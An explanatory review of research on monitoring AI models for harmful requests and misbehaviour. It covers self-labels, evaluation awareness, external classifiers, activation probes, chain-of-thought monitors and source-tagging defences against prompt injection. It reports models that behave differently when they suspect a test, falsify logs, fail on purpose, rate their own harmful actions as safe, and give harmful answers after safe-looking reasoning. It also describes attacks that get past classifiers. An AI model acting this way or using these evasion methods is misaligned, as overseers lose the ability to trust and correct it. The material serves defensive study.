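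Some unsafe answers have no warning in the reasoning. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) scored the reasoning and the answers of 15 models separately for harm. It found "escape" cases, in which harmless-looking reasoning led to a seriously harmful answer, and "leak" cases, in which harmful reasoning led to a safe one. In one leak case, a model that was asked about poisoning food considered doses and ways to hide the taste before it refused.

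### What a gap proves

Most of these studies start with failures and then check whether the model had recognised the risk. An overseer needs to know how often a model acts unsafely once it has recognised a risk, and this rate can be much lower. Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmful requests. It recognises 950 as harmful but still answers 95 of them, and it answers 25 of the 50 it misses. Then 79% of its unsafe answers follow a recognised risk, close to the figure of Mao and colleagues. Yet the model answered only 10% of the requests it recognised as harmful, compared with half of those it missed.

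A gap between label and action does limit how much the label can matter. Suppose a model labels a request "harmful" before doing anything else, and refuses in only 20% of the answers sampled after that label. Its causal use for that request is then

causal use = 0.20 − P(refuse | x, label set to benign)

which cannot be more than 0.20. The label clearly doesn't control the action, although it might still prevent one harmful answer in five.

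Agreement between the label and the action does not limit causal use in this way. If the model always refuses after "harmful", causal use is 1 − P(refuse | x, label set to benign), which could be anything from 0 to 1, as in the earlier example of two models with identical logs.

### "This is a test"

Models often state that they are being tested, a label that nobody trained them to write. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, reports how often o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, said that it was in a test of its alignment. On alignment tests, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during reinforcement learning for general capabilities, before any safety training. On tests of engineering ability, it stayed at zero.

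They also count a broader behaviour called metagaming, which is reasoning about how a task is graded, rewarded or monitored when the task doesn't mention this. It includes reasoning about hidden tests for code, whether or not the model judges the whole situation to be artificial.

Developers and outside testers now routinely report models saying that they are being tested. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 stated awareness of an alignment test in 14% of samples. Anthropic reports a significantly higher rate of such statements for Claude Sonnet 5 than for earlier models. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that they were about 30% more common for Claude Mythos Preview than for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed this increase mainly to more refusals and a new way of wording them, and less to a change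 in how the model reasoned about tests.

The choice of measure can reverse the trend. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's output contained far fewer statements that it was being tested than GPT-5.5's did. But Forkast cites OpenAI's finding that the newer model engaged in metagaming more often. These measures can differ because a model can reason about its grader without writing the word "test".

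Counting keywords is also unreliable because a model's words can change meaning during training. As o3 was trained, it increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to refer to whoever might be grading or monitoring it. It also used "Redwood", the name of a safety research organisation, for almost anything related to tests or deception. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to notice this.

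### How often the label is right

Nobody has published a simple accuracy rate for these statements, but some are clearly wrong. In one test, an o3 checkpoint was given an exam question about a virus and asked whether the text was part of a process developers use to oversee its behaviour. In OpenAI's transcript, the model switches repeatedly between yes and no, bases its guesses on datasets it seems to have invented, and finally gives the wrong answer.

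Metagaming is rare in real use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. None of the confirmed examples showed that the model knew it was in real use.

Even a low rate of false statements matters when tests are a tiny share of all traffic. Suppose a model outputs "this is a test" in 20% of tests and 0.03% of real turns, and one turn in 10,000 is a test. Ten million turns would then produce 200 correct statements and about 3,000 false ones, so only about 6% would be correct. The 0.03% comes from the broader measure and from different models, so this is only an illustration. It still shows why software should not relax its checks on the basis of a model's statement that nothing is real.

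Incentives also affect how often a model states that it is being evaluated. In one test, OpenAI and Apollo Research told the model that it was being evaluated and that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above a certain level. In a second version, they told it that a score below that level would block deployment. The model was told it was being evaluated in both versions, but its statements about this became much more common during training only in the first, where it had a reason to fail on purpose. A log of such statements therefore records when the model found the fact relevant.

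### Whether stating it changes behaviour

Apollo Research found that GPT-5 took fewer covert actions in test environments where it more often said it was being tested, but found no consistent link within individual environments and withdrew its earlier interpretation. The overall link is what we would expect if models behave well because they think someone is watching, but it came from differences between the environments. Suppose a model recognises an obvious test in 40% of samples and deceives in 2% of them, while it recognises a realistic test in 2% of samples and deceives in 10%. When the results are combined, awareness seems to prevent deception even if it makes no difference within either test.

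The changes between o3's late training and its release are also hard to interpret. For two of the tests, the table shows how often the model engaged in metagaming and how often it took a misaligned action.

| Test | Measure | Late capabilities training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | Metagaming | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Falsifying a log | Misaligned action | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Failing on purpose | Metagaming | 23.5% | 54.5% |
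| Failing on purpose | Misaligned action | 1.7% | 10.8% |

In these two tests, metagaming and misbehaviour rose and fell together. If awareness of oversight simply made the model behave, misbehaviour should have fallen as metagaming rose. On the log test, the released model may have learned to be honest for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell which.

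Anthropic obtained more direct evidence by changing the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers found features (patterns in the activations) linked to suspicious or artificial content and suppressed them. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the rate at which the model said it was being tested fell from 80% to between 0% and 40%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. This suggests that recognising the test accounted for some of the good behaviour. The experiment doesn't show whether stating that recognition also contributed, because suppressing the features changed both the internal recognition and the text.

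Developers already assume that models sometimes recognise a test without saying so. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had often said that the scenarios were tests, and because the scenarios were so similar, Anthropic expected that it was also aware of this in the runs where it said nothing. For Mythos Preview, an analysis of activations found signs in about 29% of transcripts that the model was privately considering whether it was being tested.

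One response is to make tests harder to recognise. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that models thought they were being tested about as often in simulated deployment as in real use. This similarity makes the results more representative of real use, whether or not the model says it suspects a test.

### Influences that are never stated

An influence can also change a model's judgement without appearing in its reasoning. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) studied three models used as automated judges of other models' responses. They kept 1,520 responses fixed and varied one sentence in the judge's instructions. In three versions, the sentence said that low scores would get the other model retrained, that low scores would get it shut down, or that high scores would get it deployed to millions of users. A fourth version left the sentence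 out.

The judges became somewhat more lenient. The largest change was in a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which called 33.1% of subtly harmful responses unsafe when the prompt mentioned no consequences and 23.3% when it said that high scores would lead to deployment. If anything, the mention of deployment should have made a careful judge stricter.

This judge also wrote out its reasoning. Gupta and colleagues searched for words and phrases about retraining, shutdown, deployment and stakes in all 4,560 of its chains of thought from the three versions with consequences. They found no mention of the consequences. A keyword search can miss indirect references, as o3's odd vocabulary shows, but a person reading the reasoning would probably have had no reason to suspect the instructions.

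The evidence for leniency is weaker than the paper's headline claim. The researchers report that 58 of 72 comparisons were lenient, but that count includes comparisons with no change. In some of those, the judge had never called the refusals unsafe, so its verdicts could not have become more lenient. The 72 comparisons also reuse the same baselines, so they aren't independent.

Still, the design revealed an influence that no log of verdicts could have shown, because the researchers changed the sentence and kept everything else the same. Any single verdict would have looked consistent with the reasoning before it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle to a model's motives in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. A model can produce the right output for the wrong reason, so they give models contrasting beliefs and compare what the models do.

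## Direct comparisons with external classifiers, probes and monitors

A model's own account of a request may leave things out, so an overseer can instead use a separate classifier or read the model's activations. Few researchers have compared these options with a label from the acting model. The closest comparison is *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026), in which Claude assesses each conversation straight after responding. Software appends a short instruction, and Claude writes whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation.

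On Claude Fable 5, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. They take little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. Since June 2026 they have also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. The 78% measures agreement with another model, so it can't show which was right when the two disagreed. Because the assessment comes after the response, Claude can judge its own answer as well as the request, but the assessment can't influence that answer as a self-label might.

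### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic also uses external classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A written "constitution" lists what is and isn't allowed, and language models use it to write training examples for the classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also added 23.7% to computing costs and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

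That version had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe two ways to get past them in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a harmful question through a harmless-looking codebase, or have the model use code words for chemicals so that the output seemed harmless on its own. Their "exchange classifier" reads the output together with the input, which makes both attacks harder. A self-label shares the old input classifier's weakness, unless the model reassembles the hidden question before it writes the label.

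The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair. To save money, a cheap first stage now screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate classifier. The first stage can afford many false alarms, because each one leads only to a second check. (A self-label could fill this role too, as could a red flag token.)

In the latest system the first stage is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of Claude's activations at every token. Training it is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore average the probe's score over 16 tokens to get z, and weight the loss at token t by

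weight at t = exp(z at t) / Σ exp(z at s), summed over all tokens s

A token with a score of 3 gets about 148 times the weight of one with a score of −2, so the probe receives almost no penalty for scoring the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as harmless, but a large penalty for a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange. For exchanges that reach the second stage, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

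During a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The system adds roughly 1% to computing costs. Paid red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts to break it over some 1,700 hours and found one high-risk attack. No attack drew detailed answers to all eight target questions.

The reduction in compute is better established than the gain in security. Attackers had found 13 high-risk attacks in 695,000 attempts on the older design. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic compares a refusal rate of 0.05% with the original 0.38%, but the paper's rerun of the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and the exchange classifier alone refused 0.038%.

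Anthropic keeps adjusting these safeguards. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, July 2026) reported that a new classifier blocked one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. A month later, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

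### Reading the model or asking it

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues write in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that the most direct approach to monitoring is to train the main model to classify requests. They decided against this because it could harm the model's other abilities, complicate its training and make quick fixes harder. Instead, they left the model unchanged and reused its computations for classification.

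One design branches off near the end of the model and retrains a copy of the final layer to write "harmful" or "not". It uses an estimated 4% of the main model's compute, and it detected requests about biological weapons about as well as a separate classifier that uses 25%. A linear probe with a moving average uses an estimated 0.1% and performed about as well as a classifier that uses 2%. The estimates are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture secret. The test included real jailbreak attempts, but the attackers had aimed them at other classifiers, and nobody attacked these monitors directly.

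In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared probing a model with asking it directly. The task was to detect "high-stakes" conversations, where the model's output could have serious consequences, as with medical advice. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B's activations, using conversations written by GPT-4o, and tested them on six other datasets. As one baseline, they prompted the same Llama model with the conversation and two possible verdicts, then compared the probabilities it gave them, much as an overseer would read the probability of a self-label.

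A prompted Llama initially identified high-stakes conversations better than the probes did. The probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91, similar to separate classifiers of 8 to 12 billion parameters, and used about a millionth of the compute. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. The probes overtook the prompted Llama once their training included some examples from the test datasets. Llama had no such training, so the experiment doesn't show whether a probe would beat a model trained to label its inputs.

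The probes also relied on particular words. The word "emergency" made one probe flag a harmless question about collecting a food delivery, and ethical-sounding language could hide an unethical request.

### Catching what the model already refuses

A monitor can have high recall and still add little protection, if most of what it catches are requests that the model would have refused anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, therefore measures recall on the other requests:

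recall on answered requests = P(flag | request is harmful and the model answers it)

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks and prepared each at three levels of explicitness. The indirect version implies the aim, the direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version states it without softening it. Language models wrote the new versions, and other models and two people checked that the intent stayed the same. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, then responded to every version eight times. Karne counted a request as answered if at least one response complied.

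Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered a softer version. For 297 of those (86%), two graders both judged at least one response harmful as an answer to the original request, so softer wording did not make most of these requests safer to answer.

Karne tested seven monitors. Four were guard models that read only the request. Two were probes on Gemma's activations, and the last, Latent Guard, compared those activations with averages for known harmful and harmless requests. Each monitor's threshold was set to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts. The table shows each monitor's recall on the indirect requests, and how many of the 344 it missed in a version that Gemma answered.

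| Monitor | Recall, refused requests | Recall, answered requests | Ratio | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 3.2 | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 3.2 | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 2.8 | 261 |

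Every monitor caught refused requests more often than answered ones, at all three levels. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the difference was small with indirect wording, but with direct wording it caught refused requests twice as often as answered ones. Qwen3Guard caught about 257 of the 647 indirect requests, but Gemma itself refused about 169 of those, so about two thirds of the catches added no protection. Qwen3Guard's AUROC on the same requests was 0.85, but this usual summary statistic doesn't show the overlap with Gemma's refusals. Loosening the thresholds to a false positive rate of 10% didn't close the gap, and the guard models still missed more than a third of the 344 requests.

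Combining monitors barely helped. When either of two monitors could flag a request, the best pair missed 108 requests instead of 153, but its false positive rate was 1.8%, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116 at that rate. With total false positives held to 1%, no such pair beat the best single monitor. When any of the seven monitors could flag a request, they missed 184, because each needed a stricter threshold to stay within the 1% total. Averaging two monitors' scores beat the best single monitor for only one of 21 pairs.

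Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found the opposite, that a probe and a classifier made fairly independent errors and worked better together. Their monitors were trained on jailbreaks in a single field and received the response as well as the request, while Karne's received only the request. A response with weapon instructions may be explicit even when the request is not, which may explain the difference.

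### A cue that the model and its monitors share

Karne attributes the shared blind spot to how explicitly requests are worded. In Gemma's activations, one direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and Karne measured each request's position along it in standard deviations of ordinary prompts. The indirect requests that Gemma refused averaged about 3.1, and the blunt ones about 4.9. Requests that Gemma answered stayed between 1.2 and 1.5 at every level of explicitness. Across the 344 requests, the version Gemma answered was on average 3.8 lower than the blunt version.

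A steering experiment on Qwen3Guard tested whether wording alone can change a verdict. Karne computed the average shift in the guard's activations from indirect to blunt versions of the same requests, then added it while the guard read other indirect requests, without changing their text. The share flagged rose from 26% to 91% with half the shift and to 100% with all of it. A random shift of the same size had no effect. A shift computed only from harmless requests raised the share to 96%, which suggests that the guard treats blunt phrasing itself as a sign of harm. The experiment covered one guard and one way of computing the shift, and Karne presents the result as consistent with that explanation rather than as proof.

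A self-label would probably share the blind spot, because the model writes it from the same reading of the request. If Gemma's activations register little harm in an indirect request, Gemma will likely label the request "harmless" and answer it. The label would match the model's reading of the request but be wrong in exactly the cases where the overseer needs it. A refusal token is even more vulnerable to this problem, because it is trained to predict the refusals themselves. Karne didn't ask Gemma for labels, so none of this has been tested directly.

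A label could help more against jailbreaks that wrap a harmful request in other text. Karne cites earlier work in which such wrappers suppressed refusal while the model's internal reading of harm often stayed high. In most of the unsafe answers that Mao and colleagues studied, the model had also recognised the risk before answering. In such cases, a label could report information that the model has but its answer doesn't reflect. Developers could estimate how often this happens by measuring a label's recall only on requests the model answered, which requires a few thousand sampled responses and a judge model.

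### Retraining a guard to look past wording

Karne then fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197. The table shows the results, again with thresholds set to give 1% false positives on ordinary prompts. "Alarming words" refers to harmless requests from XSTest, the set that Yeo and colleagues used to measure over-refusal.

| Training data | Recall, answered indirect requests | Harmless indirect requests flagged | Harmless requests with alarming words flagged | Mean recall, 24 other benchmarks |
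|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests, original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests, all three levels | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, all three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus borderline harmless requests | 91% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 44% |

Training on only harmful requests at all three levels raised recall to 98%, but the guard learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm and flagged harmless requests too. Adding harmless requests at the same three levels removed most of those false alarms and kept recall at 89%. The guard still flagged harmless text that contained alarming words. Another version added harmless requests with such words at every level and penalised changes from the original guard's scores on harmless text. This halved the remaining false alarms to 4.8%,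 but the guard detected fewer harmful requests that used persuasion.

In the experiments with refusal tokens, borderline examples taught a model to refuse fewer harmless requests. Here they came from an over-refusal benchmark and, surprisingly, cancelled the guard's gains on other benchmarks. Adding them to the originally worded harmful requests cut recall on answered requests to 3.5%. According to Karne, these examples are indirect and close to harmful topics, as persuasive attacks are, so the guard learned to treat that style as harmless.

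Developers who train self-labels could have the same problem. Borderline examples are safest when each style of wording appears under both labels, so that the model can't predict the label from style alone. Karne got similar results with Llama Guard 3, but nobody has tried the method on a model that labels requests and then answers them.

### Leniency towards one's own actions

An external classifier has one clear advantage over a model that reviews itself, because it does not rate its own actions. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation implies that it is their own. In the baseline, a user presents the action in a new conversation and asks for a rating. In the other conditions, the model rates an action from its own previous turn, or writes and rates the action in the same turn.

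In a test on code, when models rated their own patches in a new conversation, the ratings separated working patches from broken ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the previous turn and 0.89 when it was in the same turn, mainly because broken patches got better ratings. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed an injected instruction. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the disclosure of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation and 0 when the disclosure was its own.

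The bias was strongest for actions the model had just generated, and weak or absent when researchers put another model's or a person's action in the same place. A developer who tests a self-reviewing model on stored examples may therefore get good results that don't hold in use. Telling a model that it had written the action didn't by itself cause the bias, and giving models more room to reason didn't consistently help.

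Labelling the input before acting should avoid the most direct form of this bias, because the model has not yet produced an action and the request sits in the user's turn, as in the baseline. This is an inference, since Khullar and colleagues studied ratings of actions, not inputs, and it is most convincing for the first request in a conversation. Twenty steps into a task, much of an agent's input consists of its own earlier commands and their results, so a label on whether the situation is safe is partly a rating of its own work. The risk ratings in OpenHands are more exposed to the bias, because the model rates a command it proposed.

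Ri and colleagues' probes could often predict a refusal before the model wrote its first word, so a model can make something like a decision before it writes a label, even if the label comes before the action. It is unknown whether an unwritten decision also makes the model lenient when it labels. Researchers could test this by having a model label the same requests in a separate conversation and at the start of its own reply, then comparing recall at the same false positive rate.

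Claude's self-assessments are answers to a follow-up question about a conversation it has just taken part in, which is the format that produced the bias. They may be less affected by it because they are mainly about the user's request. Asking Claude whether it had itself done something harmful would be a harder test.

### Side effects of training a model to classify

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues worried that classification training might damage the main model. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) provides some evidence against this. Martin and Roger fine-tuned Qwen3 models to answer a classification question with a single token, 1 or 0, and computed the loss on that token alone. Training on about 42,000 conversations labelled for cyber harm left Qwen3 8B's scores on two general benchmarks almost unchanged.

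The training also helped with tasks it hadn't included. On transcripts of agents that sometimes took dangerous actions nobody had requested, a model trained on cyber harm improved 75% as much as one trained directly on such transcripts. When Qwen3 8B reasoned before giving its verdict, its AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.94, although the training hadn't included reasoning. The trained models also pointed out suspicious actions more often when summarising transcripts.

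There were two kinds of failure. In "overflowing", a model trained to spot cyberattacks also flagged chemical harm and misinformation when asked only about cyberattacks. In "sticking", the model kept answering yes to the harmful cyber requests after the researchers changed the question to whether the user was French. Sticking would be a serious fault in a self-label that names a policy, because the labels could still reflect the old policy after developers changed it. Further training on general instructions largely corrected both failures and reduced accuracy only slightly.

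This further training worked best when it came after the classification training. An ordinary training response averaged about 4,000 tokens and a classification only one, so in mixed batches the classifications had almost no influence on the loss. Training first on 3,000 classifications and then on 200,000 ordinary responses preserved the benefit, and giving the classification token extra weight also worked. A self-label before a long answer is also a tiny share of the tokens, so developers may need to give it extra weight too.

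The models in this study classified other conversations and didn't act on their verdicts, so the results don't show whether a model's label influences how it acts. They suggest that learning to write a label can improve a model's recognition of harm more generally.

### Harmful answers after safe-looking reasoning

A chain-of-thought monitor fails when the reasoning looks safe and the answer is harmful. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) studied seven reasoning models and found that the reasoning and the answer didn't match on harm in 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. They trained probes to predict from the activations during the prompt and the reasoning whether the answer would be harmful. Their preferred probe keeps the highest value that each internal feature v has reached so far:

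value at token t = max(v at 1, v at 2, ..., v at t)

With these probes, a brief sign of harm can still affect the score hundreds of tokens later. They had an average AUROC of about 0.93, compared with 0.72 for probes that read only the last token. Language models that read the reasoning and predicted whether the answer would be harmful scored between 0.66 and 0.88. The probes had an advantage over the language models because they had been trained on the task and could also use activations from the prompt.

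The probes caught only about 40% of harmful answers that followed safe-looking reasoning, at a false positive rate of 5%. Probes therefore catch some of the answers that a reasoning monitor misses, but more than half get past both. It is an open question whether a label written before the reasoning would catch any of the rest. Unlike a label at the end, it would not depend on how the reasoning turned out.

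### When the application knows the source

Deciding whether an instruction came from the user or from a web page is different from judging whether it is harmful. A model that labels the source has to infer it from text that an attacker may have written, whereas the application that assembled the input already has that information.

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, built this knowledge into the model. The application marks every token as coming from the developer, the model itself, the user (or another trusted source) or an untrusted source. The model adds a learned vector for the source to each token. It also changes the attention score, which determines how much token i draws on token j:

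score = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d + B(source of i, source of j)

The first term is the ordinary score, calculated from the content of the two tokens. B depends only on their sources. Before the final stage of training, the researchers set B to a large negative number wherever the model's or the user's tokens would draw on untrusted tokens, which blocks nearly all of that influence.

On three tests that differed from the training data, prompt injections succeeded against the original Llama 3 8B 17% to 24% of the time. After training with source labels, they succeeded at most 0.03% of the time, compared with 0.3% to 8.6% after the same training without labels. Two attacks optimised with full access to the labelled model's weights succeeded less than 2% of the time. Marking untrusted text did not protect the model without B, the mechanism that acts on the marks. When the researchers removed B from the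 trained model and kept the source vectors, injections succeeded 68% to 90% of the time, far more often than against the original model.

The model also ignores legitimate content from an untrusted source, such as a web page the user wants summarised. The training examples avoid this problem by marking only the injected instruction as untrusted and treating the rest of the document as trusted. A real application can't do this, because it can identify where a document came from but not which sentences an attacker added. The near-zero attack success rates may therefore be hard to reproduce in an assistant that has to use the whole document.

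Source labels also don't protect against a user with harmful aims. It makes sense for the application to supply the source and for the model to label what only it can judge, such as the user's intent. Kang and colleagues' defence against prompt injection divides the task in much this way.

### The methods side by side

Training can undermine each method in a different way. An external classifier has its own weights, so training the acting model doesn't change the classifier's judgement. But if the classifier's score is part of the reward, the model can still learn to produce harmful text that the classifier misses. Models trained against fixed probes evaded them in a similar way, and penalties on reasoning can teach a model to hide its plans from a chain-of-thought monitor. Self-labels are the most vulnerable, because training the model's answers also changes the weights that produce the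 labels. Keeping a probe's score out of the reward removes the direct incentive to evade it, but developers still need to recheck the probe whenever they update the model.

| Method | What it sees | Added computing cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained self-label | The request, before the answer | One token, or up to hundreds for a label in words | Requests the model itself misjudges, probably including indirect ones; harm that appears only in the answer |
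| Self-assessment after the answer | The whole conversation | A short instruction and a few tokens | Possibly the model's own harmful actions |
| External classifier | The request, the response or both | About 24% in Anthropic's first version, about 1% behind a probe | Indirect requests, if it reads only the request and has no training on such wording |
| Activation probe | The acting model's activations | Close to zero | Indirect requests; most harmful answers after safe-looking reasoning |
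| Chain-of-thought monitor | The written reasoning | A second model that reads all of it | Harmful answers after safe-looking reasoning |
| Source label from the application | Where each passage came from | Little in use, but the model needs new parts and retraining | Harmful users; attacks inside trusted content |

None of these studies tested a trained self-label against an external classifier, a probe or a chain-of-thought monitor on the same requests, so the row for self-labels rests on inference from related methods. A direct comparison would use the same training examples and false positive rate for every method, then count the harmful requests that the model answers and only the self-label flags.
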